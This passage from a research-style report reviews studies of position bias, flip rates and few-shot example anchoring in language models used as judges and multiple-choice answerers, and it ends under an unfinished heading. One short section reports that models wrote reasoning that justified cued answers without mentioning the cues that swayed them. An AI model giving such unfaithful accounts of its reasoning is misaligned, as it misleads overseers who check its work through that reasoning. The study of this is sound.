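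The highest flip rates come from comparisons of nearly identical texts. For a benchmark announced in April 2026, LechMazur (2026) had models compare two lightly edited versions of the same story in both orders, with the option not to pick a clear winner. Among pairs where a model picked a winner in both orders, the median model reversed its verdict on 45%, and GPT-5.4, with reasoning set to high, on 66%. On average, models chose the story they saw first 63% of the time and rated it 0.26 points higher on a seven-point scale. Mistral Large 3 tended to favor the story it saw second.

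A judge that chose at random would reverse its verdict on half of the pairs, so the median of 45% is close to random, although the 63% also shows a lean. GPT-5.4's rate is too high for random choice, and position must account for most of it. A flip rate can also be low because the model often declines to choose. Xiaomi's MiMo V2 Pro had the lowest rate, at 20%, but gave clear verdicts in only 55% of cases.

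Judges also flip on texts that differ more. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) had four judges each compare 1,200 pairs of summaries, without allowing ties. Flip rates ranged from 24% for GPT-OSS-120b to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1.

Flip rates are lower where one reply is clearly better. On LLMBar, a set of paired replies with a known winner, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that Qwen3-1.7B reversed 32.0% of its verdicts, while MiniMax's much stronger models reversed between 11.7% and 14.7%. Across eight judges, accuracy and flip rate correlated at −0.957. Ok and colleagues found a similar link on multiple-choice tests, and part of that link again follows from arithmetic.

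However, *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) concludes that position bias "has almost disappeared" from the language models used as judges in 2026. Its experiments found position bias in eight decision models but in none of the five language models tested. Jev had one of the smallest biases among the decision models, with an average shift of 8 points, compared with at most 6 for the 2026 language models.

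An average shift misses flips that cancel each other out, as Jev's nearly did in one of the political science studies. This cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 also had strong leans on stories and research proposals. The choice of models and texts must matter too.

Flips are partly predictable. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) recorded the internal activity of four judges while they compared two replies in one order, and trained a linear classifier on it to predict whether swapping the order would change the verdict. For all four judges, the classifier predicted flips better than methods that did not use the internal activity.

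Developers also use judges called *reward models* to score a model's replies during training. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found position bias in strong reward models when a prompt contained a list of options. Training on such scores could pass this bias on to a more capable model.

### When reasoning settles the answer

These results suggest that reasoning removes an order effect when it leads to a clear answer, but not when the options are still close afterwards. GPT-5.4 is the best comparison because it reasoned at length in two of the experiments. It flipped on 16% of the research proposals, where one version contained a real flaw, and on 66% of the stories, where neither version had to be better. The story figure leaves out pairs without a clear verdict, but that is unlikely to explain a fourfold difference.

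Buchanan and Foster directly varied how close two portfolios were in attractiveness, using seven open models that answered without reasoning. When one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk, the models chose it in all 1,260 comparisons, regardless of order. When a higher return came with a higher risk, position decided the choice in 14% of pairs. This rose to 42% when the two portfolios were equally attractive by the models' own estimated preferences. These results match the preference-gap model's predictions but contradict a statement elsewhere in the paper that position matters only for identical portfolios.

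But the explanation has exceptions. MMLU questions have correct answers in Chinese as well as in English, yet GPT-5.2 had a 20.8-point gap in Chinese with a reasoning prompt. V3.2's gap in English grew with the same prompt. Reasoning also increased the bonus for first place in Llama, Ministral and Gemma, which would not have happened if it only widened or narrowed the gap between options.

This explanation can also become circular, because after any flip someone can say that the reasoning had not settled the answer. Avoiding this requires a measure of how close the options are that does not depend on the flips, such as Buchanan and Foster's three kinds of pairs. They did not report the rates for each kind of pair for models that reasoned first, which would have been a direct test.

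Opus 4.6 is the hardest case to fit because it usually found the decisive flaw in the research proposals in one order, yet it changed its choice on almost half of the pairs when the order was swapped. Ebadian and colleagues found that models often notice a flaw but give it too little weight, for example because the flawed procedure is common practice or because the text describes it in detail. Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were right in both orders more often when they were told that one version contained a flaw, and more often still when they were told the type of flaw. For these models, reasoning worked better when the prompt made clear which difference should decide the choice.

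## Why order affects the choice

The usual explanation for why order affects a language model's choice combines three claims. Causal attention lets a model use earlier options when processing later ones, but not the reverse. Position encodings, together with attention that concentrates on early tokens, give some positions in the prompt more weight than others. Training then adds habits, such as favouring a particular answer letter. There is strong evidence that order can affect a model's calculations, but much weaker evidence about why a given model favours one position over another.

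### How a model reads two options

Almost all current language models are *transformers*. A transformer keeps a set of numbers for each token, called its *hidden state*, and updates it in a series of layers. In each layer, attention gives every token a weighted average of information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. Under causal attention, the average can include only the token itself and those before it. Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, write this restriction as

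$$h_t = f(x_1, x_2, \dots, x_t)$$

where *hₜ* is the hidden state of the token at place *t* and the *x*s are the tokens up to that place. A two-option version of the question about warm hands shows what follows from it:

```
Which surface makes the most heat?
A. dry skin
B. wet skin
Answer:
```

While the model processes "dry skin", it can use the question but not "wet skin", which comes later. While it processes "wet skin", it can use both the question and "dry skin". The hidden states for "wet skin" can therefore contain a comparison of the two surfaces, and those for "dry skin" cannot. The last token can draw on both options, but it can't go back and revise the earlier states. Swapping the options swaps these roles:

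| Hidden states of | Can depend on, dry skin first | Can depend on, wet skin first |
|---|---|---|
| "dry skin" | question, dry skin | question, wet skin, dry skin |
| "wet skin" | question, dry skin, wet skin | question, wet skin |
| "Answer:" | everything | everything |

The same words therefore produce different hidden states in the two orders, which changes the information available at the last token. We can't tell from this alone which option benefits. The later option might gain because the model has already compared it with the earlier one, or lose because the comparison revealed its faults.

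Order can also affect the choice through the model's architecture. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* that only two parts of a transformer treat a token differently depending on where it appears: the causal mask, which hides later tokens, and the *position encodings*, which give the attention mechanism each token's position. They changed the mask to let the options attend to each other in both directions, and assigned positions by the options' relevance instead of their place in the prompt. They proved that the output then cannot depend on the order of the options. The proof assumes that each option keeps its letter when the options are reordered, so in an ordinary lettered list a preference for the token "A" could survive even in such a model.

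### Moving a passage instead of the options

Ok and Lee tested how much it matters which text a model can use when it processes an option. They gave 21 models, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, reading-comprehension questions with four options each. Average accuracy was 69.3% when the passage came before the question and options and 54.5% when it came after them, a gap of 14.7 points. Removing the passage gave almost the same accuracy as putting it last, so the models made very little use of the passage when it came last.

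The gap may also arise because the models have seen fewer prompts with the passage last. But instruction-tuned models should have had more practice with passage-first prompts than the base models they came from, and their gap was about the same (14.1 points, compared with 14.7 for the base models). Giving the models five solved examples in the passage-last format raised accuracy by only 3.1 points. These results make unfamiliarity unlikely to be the main cause, but they don't rule it out, since both kinds of model share the same original training. Forgetting the options is a less plausible cause, because the models could repeat them correctly 94.7% of the time with the passage last and 93.5% with it first.

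The researchers then intervened directly:

| Prompt | Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage first | Block attention from the options to the passage | 69.3% | 42.5% |
| Passage last | Copy in the options' hidden states from the passage-first prompt | 54.5% | 60.5% |
| Passage last | Repeat the options after the passage | 54.5% | 62.8% |

The copying experiment is the most informative, and it recovered about 40% of the gap. The prompt stayed the same and only the options' hidden states in the middle-to-late layers changed, so the improvement must come from what those states contained. The blocking experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Accuracy fell well below 54.5%, although in both cases the last token had access to the passage and the options did not. The block must have disrupted something else, perhaps because the models were not trained with attention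 blocked this way.

Models that read in both directions had much smaller gaps. Flan-T5, whose encoder reads the whole prompt at once, lost 2.3 points, and Dream, a language model that fills in text in several passes, lost almost nothing. FalconMamba-7B uses no attention but still reads from left to right, and its gap was 18.5 points. Being limited to earlier tokens therefore seems to matter more than using attention. BERT and its relatives also read in both directions and had almost no gap, but they seem to have answered close to chance, so they had little accuracy to lose.

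Gemini 3 Flash's gap also fell from 11.8 points when it answered directly to 2.0 when it reasoned step by step in writing. The reasoning comes after the whole prompt, so each new token can draw on the passage and the options together. Similarly, a model that restates two options before choosing should be able to process the first again with the second in context. Reasoning could reduce an order effect in this way, though Ok and Lee did not test it on reordered options.

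Ok and Lee's 14.7-point gap does not estimate an order effect between options, because a model that cannot use the passage lacks the facts it needs, while a model reading one option before its rival usually lacks much less. The gap did vary with the correct answer's position. It was 22.4 points when the correct answer was at A and 9.9 when it was at D. Ok and Lee attribute this to D's closeness to the passage. The mask alone cannot explain the difference, because it hides a late passage from all four options equally. Position encodings could make closeness matter, but a tendency to answer D when the passage is of little use would produce the same result.

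### Early tokens, recent tokens and depth

The most common position encoding, *rotary position embedding* (RoPE), rotates the numbers that attention compares by an angle proportional to each token's position. As a result, the match between two tokens tends to weaken as the distance between them grows, which favours recent tokens. The causal mask favours early tokens, because information from them can reach the end of the prompt by more routes.

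Suppose a prompt has just four tokens, one each for the question, the first option, the second option and the answer. Each token attends equally to itself and everything before it. After one layer, the answer token's state is an even mixture of all four. In the next layer, it averages states that are already mixtures. The first option has by then entered the second option's state, but not the reverse. The table shows what the answer token's state consists of after several layers:

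| Layers | Question | First option | Second option | Answer token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 52% | 27% | 15% | 6% |
| 3 | 72% | 20% | 6% | 2% |
| 10 | 99.7% | 0.3% | 0.005% | almost 0% |

The first option's share is 1.9 times the second's after two layers and 3.1 times after three, although no layer prefers it.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved a general version of this in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*. In a network made only of causal attention, the first token's share approaches 100% as layers are added, for any learned weights within certain bounds. That token is normally part of the instructions, so the theorem is not directly about the first option. It also does not literally describe a real model, because a model in which both options' shares were close to zero, as in the last row of the table, could not answer questions. Real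 transformers have *residual connections*, which preserve a token's existing state by adding each layer's result to it, and they learn to attend to what is relevant. The proof leaves out residual connections and feed-forward networks.

Wu and colleagues also analysed what happens when attention weakens with distance. If each token of distance multiplies attention by *e*⁻ᵐ, then after *t* layers the share of a token *x* places back grows and shrinks roughly like

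$$\binom{t+x}{x}\,e^{-mx}$$

The first factor counts the routes from that token to the end, and the second is the penalty for distance. The product is largest at about

$$x^* = \frac{t}{e^m - 1}$$

With *m* = 0.1, the peak is 19 tokens back for two layers and 190 tokens back for twenty. More layers move it towards the start of the prompt, and a stronger penalty moves it towards the end. Earlier options have the advantage if the whole list comes after the peak, and later options do if it comes before. So even this simplified theory allows either primacy or recency, depending on the length of the prompt and the design of the model. RoPE's penalty has a different shape and is much weaker, but the same trade-off applies.

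To check the theory, Wu and colleagues trained small attention-only networks. Each network saw eight labeled items, then another item, and had to give the label of the one that matched it. During training, the match was equally likely to be at any position, yet the networks did better when it came early. This bias grew with the number of layers, and distance penalties weakened it. Because the researchers controlled the number of layers and the distance penalties, the experiment shows that both affect the bias, though only in networks far simpler than a language model.

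Measurements on real models show the opposite tendency. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) found that in GPT-2, GPT-Neo and Phi-2, the influence of the most recent words rose steadily with depth, while that of the earliest words was weak and shrank. These models were predicting the next word of ordinary text, for which recent words are usually the most useful. The result suggests that trained weights can outweigh the tendency the theorem describes, though it doesn't contradict the theorem. The work of Wu and colleagues is best described as identifying a contributing cause of position bias, although MIT News' *Unpacking the bias of large language models* announced it as the discovery of the underlying cause. The same article says that training data also contribute.

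### Attention on the first token

Many language models put a large share of their attention on the first token of the prompt, even when that token means very little. Researchers call this an *attention sink*. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) explains that the first token is a natural place for a sink because every later token can attend to it. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo et al., 2025) argues that sinks keep a model from mixing information between tokens too much. Attention weights must add up to 100%, so putting most of the weight on a token with little content leaves the other tokens' states nearly unchanged.

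Heavy attention to the start of a prompt is therefore not evidence that a model prefers the first option, which may come hundreds of tokens later. But attention sinks may still contribute to primacy. In *Lost in the Middle*, Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) trained two sizes of GPT-2 and a small Llama model from scratch on lists of 64 random nouns. In one task, a model had to repeat the whole list in any order. The models tended to begin with the first word in the list, even though any word was an equally good start and the training answers were in random order. T5, whose encoder reads in both directions, started at each position in the list almost equally often.

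The researchers then disrupted the attention layers with the strongest sinks, and the primacy disappeared. The same disruption had no significant effect on another task, which asked only for the last few words. This intervention links sinks to primacy, but it also made the GPT-2 models worse at recalling the rest of the list, so it did more than remove a preference. Starting at the top may also be a good way to recall a whole list, a reason that doesn't apply when a model has to pick one option.

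### What training can teach

Training changes a model's weights but not its mask, and the change in weights alone can determine which positions have an advantage. When Salvatore and colleagues trained models only to recall the last few words of a list, the models did best on words near the end (recency). The GPT-2 models that learned both this task and a second one did best at the two ends of the list and worst in the middle.

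Training data can make a network prefer certain positions only if the network's design gives it a way to tell them apart. Wu and colleagues trained small networks on data in which the matching item was always first or last. Networks with position encodings learned to favour both ends. A network with a causal mask and no position encoding learned to favour only the beginning, although the matching item was equally common at both ends.

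For full-size language models, the training explanation is mostly conjecture. *A Survey on Selection Bias in Large Language Models* (He, Zheng and Han, 2026) suggests that "A" and "1" are common at the start of lists in web pages and teaching materials, and that a model falls back on such patterns when it is uncertain. It adds that the correct answers in tuning data may be unevenly spread across positions. Rankings and search results also tend to begin with the best item, which could train a model to favor earlier items. Testing these ideas would require counting such patterns in a model's training data and then changing them, and the survey reports no such test.

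Questions written by other models are one likely source of uneven data. In *Is This Collection Worth My LLM's Time?* (2025), GPT-4o put the correct answer at B or C in around 80% of the questions it wrote. At least one of those letters was therefore correct about 40% of the time or more, so training on these questions could teach a model to favour it. In mathematics, most of the models that Tang and colleagues tested tended to put the correct answer at A. A developer can remove this skew by shuffling the options before training. Neither study tested whether a model trained on the unshuffled questions would learn to favour particular letters.

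There is better evidence that further training can remove a preference. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) tested two models on questions from the American bar exam. Llama 2 chose C too often, and Llama 3 chose both C and D too often. Fine-tuning on about 75 to 125 samples brought Llama 2 close to an even spread and reduced Llama 3's preference for D. Fine-tuning did not change the mask or position encodings, so they cannot have determined these preferences by themselves. But the experiment does not show where the preferences came from. Fine-tuning may also have made the models better at the questions, which would leave fewer near-ties for a preference to decide.

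### Reward models

Reward models are another possible source of a learned preference. *One Bias After Another* tested five of them on multiple-choice questions. Each prompt contained a question and four options, and the reward model scored possible replies such as "The answer is B" followed by the text of option B. The researchers placed the correct answer at each position in turn and measured how often it got the highest score.

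Four of the five models favoured the first option over the last, while an older model based on DeBERTa favoured the last. On grade-school mathematics, the standard deviation of accuracy across positions was 27.7 points for the DeBERTa model and between 7.6 and 17.2 for the others. On MMLU, it was 15.0 for the DeBERTa model and between 0.8 and 5.3 for the others. Letters cannot be the whole cause, because position still affected accuracy when the options formed an ordinary sentence without letters. On the mathematics questions, accuracy then differed between first and last place by 37.2 points for the DeBERTa model and 24.3 points for the strongest reward model.

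In reinforcement learning, a model writes replies, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. If correct answers score higher when they come first in the list, training pushes the model more strongly towards first options than towards others. The paper argues that a bias could spread this way, but it doesn't include a training experiment to test this. It also notes that developers rarely train reward models on multiple-choice questions, so the bias may spread only through prompts that happen to contain a list.

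The researchers also tried to remove the bias from inside. They averaged the hidden states for replies that chose a given position, subtracted the average for replies that chose other positions, and scaled the result to length one. This gave a direction *p* for each position. They then removed that direction from every hidden state *h*:

$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

This edit cut the DeBERTa model's standard deviation from 27.7 to 4.3 points on mathematics and from 15.0 to 7.7 on MMLU, so much of its bias depended on a simple signal for position. The same edit left the strongest reward model's standard deviation almost unchanged on mathematics (7.6 points before and 7.7 after), so its bias must have a more complicated basis.

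DeBERTa has no causal mask and reads in both directions, yet it had the largest bias of the five models, so a causal mask is not necessary for a position bias. Without one, position encodings can still give a model information about order, and training can turn that information into a bias. DeBERTa was also much weaker than the other models. In another of the paper's tests, it preferred a correct mathematical solution to an incorrect one only 49.5% of the time, so most of its choices may have been near-ties.

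### Tracing a preference to parts of a model

In *Anchored Answers*, Li and Gao (2024) looked for the source of a preference for answering A in GPT-2, a family of small models from 2019. On five sets of questions in which A was never correct, GPT-2 Large answered A between 98% and 100% of the time, and GPT-2 Small between 32% and 63%. The preference persisted when the questions and options were random words or characters.

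Their main tool, the *logit lens*, converts the contribution of one part of a network into scores for the words in its vocabulary. Most of A's advantage came from a few late layers, and much of it from single vectors in those layers' feed-forward networks. In GPT-2 Large, the words that one such vector promoted most included "A", "An" and "Aires". A vector in GPT-2 Medium promoted "a", "an" and "another". These vectors seem to be more related to English words than to lists, which suggests a preference for the label A. But A was also always the first option, so a preference for the position remains possible.

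So far this is only an observation, since a part of the network can promote A without being the reason that A wins. To test for cause, Li and Gao edited the vectors:

$$v' = v - u_A + 8\,u_c$$

Here *u* is the set of weights that the model uses to score a letter, and *c* is another letter. After the edit, GPT-2 Small answered 100% of the questions correctly on several tests, including one on common sense with five options per question. A model that weak could hardly have known all the answers. *c* appears to stand for the correct letter in the paper's notation, in which case the edit itself supplied the answer. The experiment shows that changing one vector can override the preference for A, but not that GPT-2 would have chosen well without that preference. Subtracting the part for A without adding anything would have tested that more cleanly.

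Li and Gao also took certain parts of the model, called *attention heads*, and swapped their attention to A with their attention to the correct letter. This raised GPT-2 Medium's accuracy above 90% on one two-option test but had little effect on most others, and they conclude that the feed-forward networks matter more. Fitch's experiment with Gemma did not support an unrelated idea about attention, that models copy the first matching phrase.

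*From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) summarizes evidence that newer models answer a multiple-choice question in two steps, first selecting an option's content and then converting it into a letter. It also cites work that identified attention heads contributing to a preference for certain symbols. A preference could arise at either step. Changing the labels should make little difference if it arises while the model compares the contents, but a preference that arises during the conversion should follow the letter. This may be why experiments that vary both position and label find different mixtures of the two effects in different models.

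The same paper warns that an internal signal can predict a model's errors without causing them. The classifiers that predict whether a judge will reverse its verdict show that the information is present in the model, but not that the model acts on it. The warning also applies to the link between a model's label prior and its positional skew. Ok and colleagues measured both from the model's outputs and make no claim about the internal mechanism.

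### The same mask, opposite preferences

If the causal mask determined which position gains, every model with such a mask would favour the same one. GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 already differ, but they come from different companies, and their designs are not public. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found the same disagreement within one family of open models, Qwen 1.5. The models had to choose the better of two replies, and the table shows how often they were right:

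| Model size | Better reply first | Better reply second |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 billion | 36.3% | 66.2% |
| 4 billion | 29.5% | 76.6% |
| 7 billion | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| 32 billion | 74.2% | 74.8% |
| 72 billion | 79.6% | 69.5% |
| 110 billion | 87.2% | 75.7% |

The two smallest models strongly favoured the second reply, and the two largest favoured the first. Larger models usually have more layers, so the trend fits the prediction that depth helps early tokens. But larger models also differ in what they have learned, and this comparison cannot separate that effect from the effect of depth.

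An experiment in the same study tested the mask's role more directly. Wang and colleagues suspected that causal attention favours earlier content and RoPE favours later content. They blocked all attention between the two replies but kept the position encodings. If they were right, both models should have moved towards the second reply. These are the results on reasoning questions:

| Model | Attention between replies | Better reply first | Better reply second |
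|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | normal | 80.3% | 66.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | blocked | 43.7% | 66.7% |
| Qwen 1.5 7B | normal | 62.1% | 54.3% |
| Qwen 1.5 7B | blocked | 60.7% | 44.1% |

Llama shifted as predicted, from a 14-point advantage for the first reply to a 23-point advantage for the second. In Qwen, the first reply's advantage instead grew from 8 points to 17. Attention from the second reply to the first had therefore helped the first reply in Llama and the second reply in Qwen. Neither model had trained with this attention blocked, and both became less accurate overall, so part of the change may be damage caused by blocking it. Even so, the same change to the same kind of mask moved the two models in opposite directions, so the mask's effect depends on each model's learned weights.

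A fixed advantage for early or late tokens also cannot explain why Llama 3 8B, in experiments by Yin and colleagues, favoured the first of two strong job applicants but the second of two weak ones, because the mask and the encodings are the same in both cases. The later option's hidden states can contain a comparison with the earlier option, which might explain this reversal because the result of the comparison depends on what the options are. The model's weights are public, so researchers could block the attention between the two résumés and see whether the reversal disappears.

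## How examples in the prompt pull the choice

Prompts often contain a few solved sample questions before the real one. These *few-shot examples* show the model what kind of question to expect and how to format its answer, but they also show it particular answers. *Example anchoring* is a pull on the model's choice towards an answer, label or position in the examples. In this made-up prompt, both examples have the answer A:

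```
Which animal is a mammal?
A. whale
B. shark
Answer: A

Which melts at a lower temperature?
A. ice
B. iron
Answer: A

Which surface makes the most heat when rubbed?
A. wet skin
B. dry skin
Answer:
```

The correct answer is B, but the examples may pull the model towards A for a reason unrelated to skin. This pull adds to any preference the model already has for the first option.

### Four kinds of pull

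If a prompt's two examples both have the answer A on the top line, and the real question also has A on top, a model that answers A could be copying the examples' most frequent label, copying the last example's label, or choosing the same position as their answers. Other prompts can distinguish these explanations. If three examples have the answers A, A and B, the most frequent label is A but the last is B. If the original two examples are followed by a question with B on the top line and A on the bottom, a model copying the label would choose the bottom line, while one following the position would choose the top.

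A prompt can also name an option as an example without solving any question, as in "Reply with one letter, such as B". There is little direct evidence on whether this draws models towards B. The closest comes from *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, in which Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 an irrelevant fact about one wrong option, such as which letter of the alphabet option B starts with. GPT-3.5 then chose that option 14 percentage points more often, although the prompt warned that the fact might be irrelevant. But the fact described the option as well as naming it, so the experiment doesn't show that naming an option is enough by itself.

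*Anchoring* more often means the effect of a number on an estimate. Lou and Sun (2024), in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, asked three OpenAI models questions such as how warm it would be in Ottawa, and added someone's prediction of either 60°F or 76°F. Across all the questions, only 11 of 162 comparisons went against the direction of the added number. Such a number may be useful information, and an estimate can move part of the way towards it. But the correct letter for one question is normally no guide to the next, and a model that has to pick one letter cannot move part of the way from A to B.

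### Frequent and recent labels in GPT-3

The early evidence comes from *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021), in which GPT-3 classified film reviews as "Positive" or "Negative". The prompts contained solved examples but no list of options, so the position of an option could not have affected GPT-3's answers.

The smallest version of GPT-3 tested favoured whichever label was more common in the examples, but the last label could matter even more. After three Positive examples followed by one Negative, the model answered Negative almost 90% of the time, although half of the test reviews were positive. Balancing the labels did not remove the bias. After two Positive examples followed by two Negative ones, the model still strongly favoured Negative. Changing only the order of four examples could raise accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%.

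The model also copied whole answers. When asked to complete factual statements, such as where someone was born, it repeated one of the four example answers 50.2% of the time, although one of them was correct only 24.7% of the time. It overused answers from the last two examples more than those from the first two.

To measure the pull, Zhao and colleagues replaced the review with "N/A", which gives no reason to choose either label. After one Negative example and one Positive one, GPT-3 assigned Positive a probability of 61.8%. Their correction, *contextual calibration*, divides each label's probability by the probability that label received for "N/A". Positive is then chosen only if its original probability is above 61.8%, which is the same as subtracting 0.48 from its log-odds and choosing it if the result is above zero. The 0.48 combines the pull of the examples with any bias GPT-3 already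 had toward the word "Positive". Separating the two would require running the same test with different examples.

### When every example has the same answer

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues tested models on multiple-choice prompts in which the answer to every example was A. According to Chua and colleagues, the models then wrote reasoning that justified A on a new question. But when Chua and colleagues tried the same test on a June 2023 version of GPT-3.5, the effect was too weak for them to use.

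GPT-3.5 did pick up patterns from the examples, but a visible mark affected its choices much more than a repeated letter. When a black square stood beside the correct option in every example and beside a wrong option in the real question, the model chose the marked option 64% of the time. Without the squares, it chose that same option 12.5% of the time.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer version of the test that used B instead of A. GPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro saw three solved examples and then a medical question, with 100 questions in total. When the answer to all three examples was B but the correct answer to the medical question was not, the models chose B only 1% or 2% of the time. If they had been copying the examples, their accuracy should also have risen when B was correct, but it stayed the same for Claude and fell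 by 1 point for GPT-5 and 7 points for Gemini.

These models answer most such questions correctly, so there may have been few where two options were nearly tied and the examples could change the choice. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the same models followed a stronger cue, a false hint in the prompt such as "The correct answer is option B", 74% to 85% of the time. Three identical answers are also weak evidence of a pattern, since three randomly placed correct answers on a four-option test all have the same letter one time in 16. The result therefore doesn't rule out copying after a longer run of identical answers.

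A model's written reasoning doesn't reliably show whether the examples influenced its choice. Chua and colleagues read 1,040 responses that had followed a misleading cue, and none of the responses influenced by examples mentioned the examples. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models acknowledged cues, including misleading examples, much more reliably than models such as GPT-4o. A more direct check is to change the examples and see whether the answer changes.

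### MedGemma and the letter A

The largest shift after adding ordinary examples comes from *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026). The study tested MedGemma, Google's medical language model, on 4,183 questions from Indian medical entrance exams. The main experiment used the 4-billion-parameter version, with and without three solved examples. The correct answer was A for 32.2% of the questions.

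| Prompt | Accuracy | Answers that were A | Reported lean | Accuracy gained from content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, no examples | 47.6% | 45.9% | 0.137 | 20 points |
| Direct answer, three examples | 35.7% | 76.0% | 0.472 | 6 points |
| Step by step, no examples | 41.9% | 52.3% | 0.275 | 14 points |
| Step by step, three examples | 40.8% | 68.4% | 0.413 | 11 points |

The last column is calculated from the published letter distributions. A model that ignored the questions but answered A, B, C and D as often as MedGemma did with three examples would score 30.0%. MedGemma scored only 5.7 points more than that, compared with 20.4 points more when it had no examples. The examples therefore led it to make very little use of the options' content, though written reasoning partly reversed this effect.

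The reported lean is meant to be the average gap, across the four letters, between how often MedGemma chose a letter and how often that letter was correct. The reported values are 0.137 without examples and 0.472 with them, but the published distributions give 0.069 and 0.219. With either pair of values, the lean more than tripled when examples were added.

It is less clear that MedGemma was copying the examples. The paper does not give the examples' answers, and it calls the examples "curated" in one place and "randomly sampled" in another. The researchers also planned versions with random examples, equally frequent labels and two other example orders. Any of these would have helped to identify the cause, but the paper reports no results for them.

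MedGemma already favoured A without examples, so the examples may have strengthened that preference by confusing the model and creating more near-ties between options. Some of the lean could also come from how the researchers extracted the answers. They took the first valid letter in each reply, so the English word "A" could have been counted as a choice. When they read the letter probabilities directly, without examples, the lean almost disappeared (0.013) and accuracy rose to 51.8%. The 27-billion-parameter version also had a small lean under this method (0.054) and was 64.5% accurate. Reading the probabilities after the three examples would have shown whether the lean towards A came from the model or from the extraction method.

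The paper's results on reordering the real options also need caution. It reports that MedGemma changed its answer 59.1% of the time on average, and that moving every option by one place cut accuracy from 47.6% to 20.2%, which is below chance. But in a separate experiment on 1,000 of the questions, accuracy averaged 45.1% across four orders and varied little between them. The paper doesn't explain this discrepancy. Marking the moved options against the original answer key would produce this kind of discrepancy.

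### Five examples and eight models

Li and colleagues also tested whether examples change the placement gap. They gave all eight models the same published set of five-example prompts for MMLU. The gaps are in percentage points, and the two columns without examples repeat the earlier results.

| Model | Direct answer, no examples | Direct answer, five examples | Step by step, no examples | Step by step, five examples |
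|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 19.8 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

When the models answered directly, the examples widened the gap in three of them and narrowed it in five. The smallest model changed most, and its accuracy fell by 56.9 points when the correct answer moved from A to B, so it must have been answering A to a large share of the questions. Size does not explain the whole pattern, since the gap also grew in the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2 but shrank in Qwen3-8B.

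Examples that included written reasoning did much less harm. With them, five of the eight models had gaps below 2 points, but GPT-5.2's gap rose from 3.6 to 8.1 points.

Li and colleagues suggest that uneven labels in the examples may contribute, but they do not report how often each letter was correct, so a larger gap could come from copying or from some other effect of a longer prompt. A smaller gap does not rule out copying, because a pull towards D, for instance, could offset a model's own preference for A.

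### The order of the examples

Even with perfectly balanced labels, the examples have to come in some order. Pham, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Rapid Selection and Ordering of In-Context Demonstrations via Prompt Embedding Clustering*, put the same five examples in all 120 orders and compared the model's hidden state at the last token of the prompt, just before it answers. Prompts with the same first or last example tended to have similar hidden states, and the first example usually had the stronger effect. The pattern appeared in several open model families, from GPT-2 to Qwen 2.5.

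Pham and colleagues looked for a cause by training small transformers with and without a causal mask and position encodings. The causal mask made the beginning of the prompt more influential, and the mask and position encodings together made the end more influential. This fits the explanation of primacy and recency among options. It doesn't contradict the finding that GPT-3 copied the last label, because it concerns how much an example affects the hidden state, not which answer the example favours. Two prompts that begin with the same example can have similar hidden states without leading the model to repeat that example's answer.

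A first example can also matter because of how useful it is. Malik (2024), in *Lost in the Logic*, gave GPT-3.5 up to five worked examples before logic puzzles from the American law school admission test. When GPT-3.5 saw several examples, its accuracy depended more on how well the first one worked alone than on any other example. It also did better when the correct answer was option E than when it was option A, and this difference varied in size with the number of examples.

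Newer models are still sensitive to the order of examples. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, asked ten leading models to rate 200 sentences from film reviews on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. Each prompt contained 25 examples, five for each rating, so no label was more frequent than another. The researchers then made three separate changes:

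| Change | Lowest flip rate | Highest flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse the scale, so that 1 means very positive | 8.5% (GPT-5.4) | 19.5% (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 4 Maverick) |
| Reorder the examples | 10.0% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 33.0% (Llama 4 Maverick) |
| Move some or all of the examples after the sentence | 13.5% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 61.5% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |

The flip rate here is the share of sentences whose rating changed at least once. The rows are not directly comparable because the researchers tried two versions of the scale, four orders of examples and three placements, and each extra version is another chance for a flip. Some flips could also be random. They checked for this only with the reversed scale at a higher temperature. In that test, six of the ten models changed their ratings clearly more often than when they received the same prompt twice.

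The results show that the order of the examples can still affect a model's ratings when the labels are balanced. The flip rate does not record which rating the model moved to, so the results do not show whether the models copied the last label.

### Crossing the examples with the options

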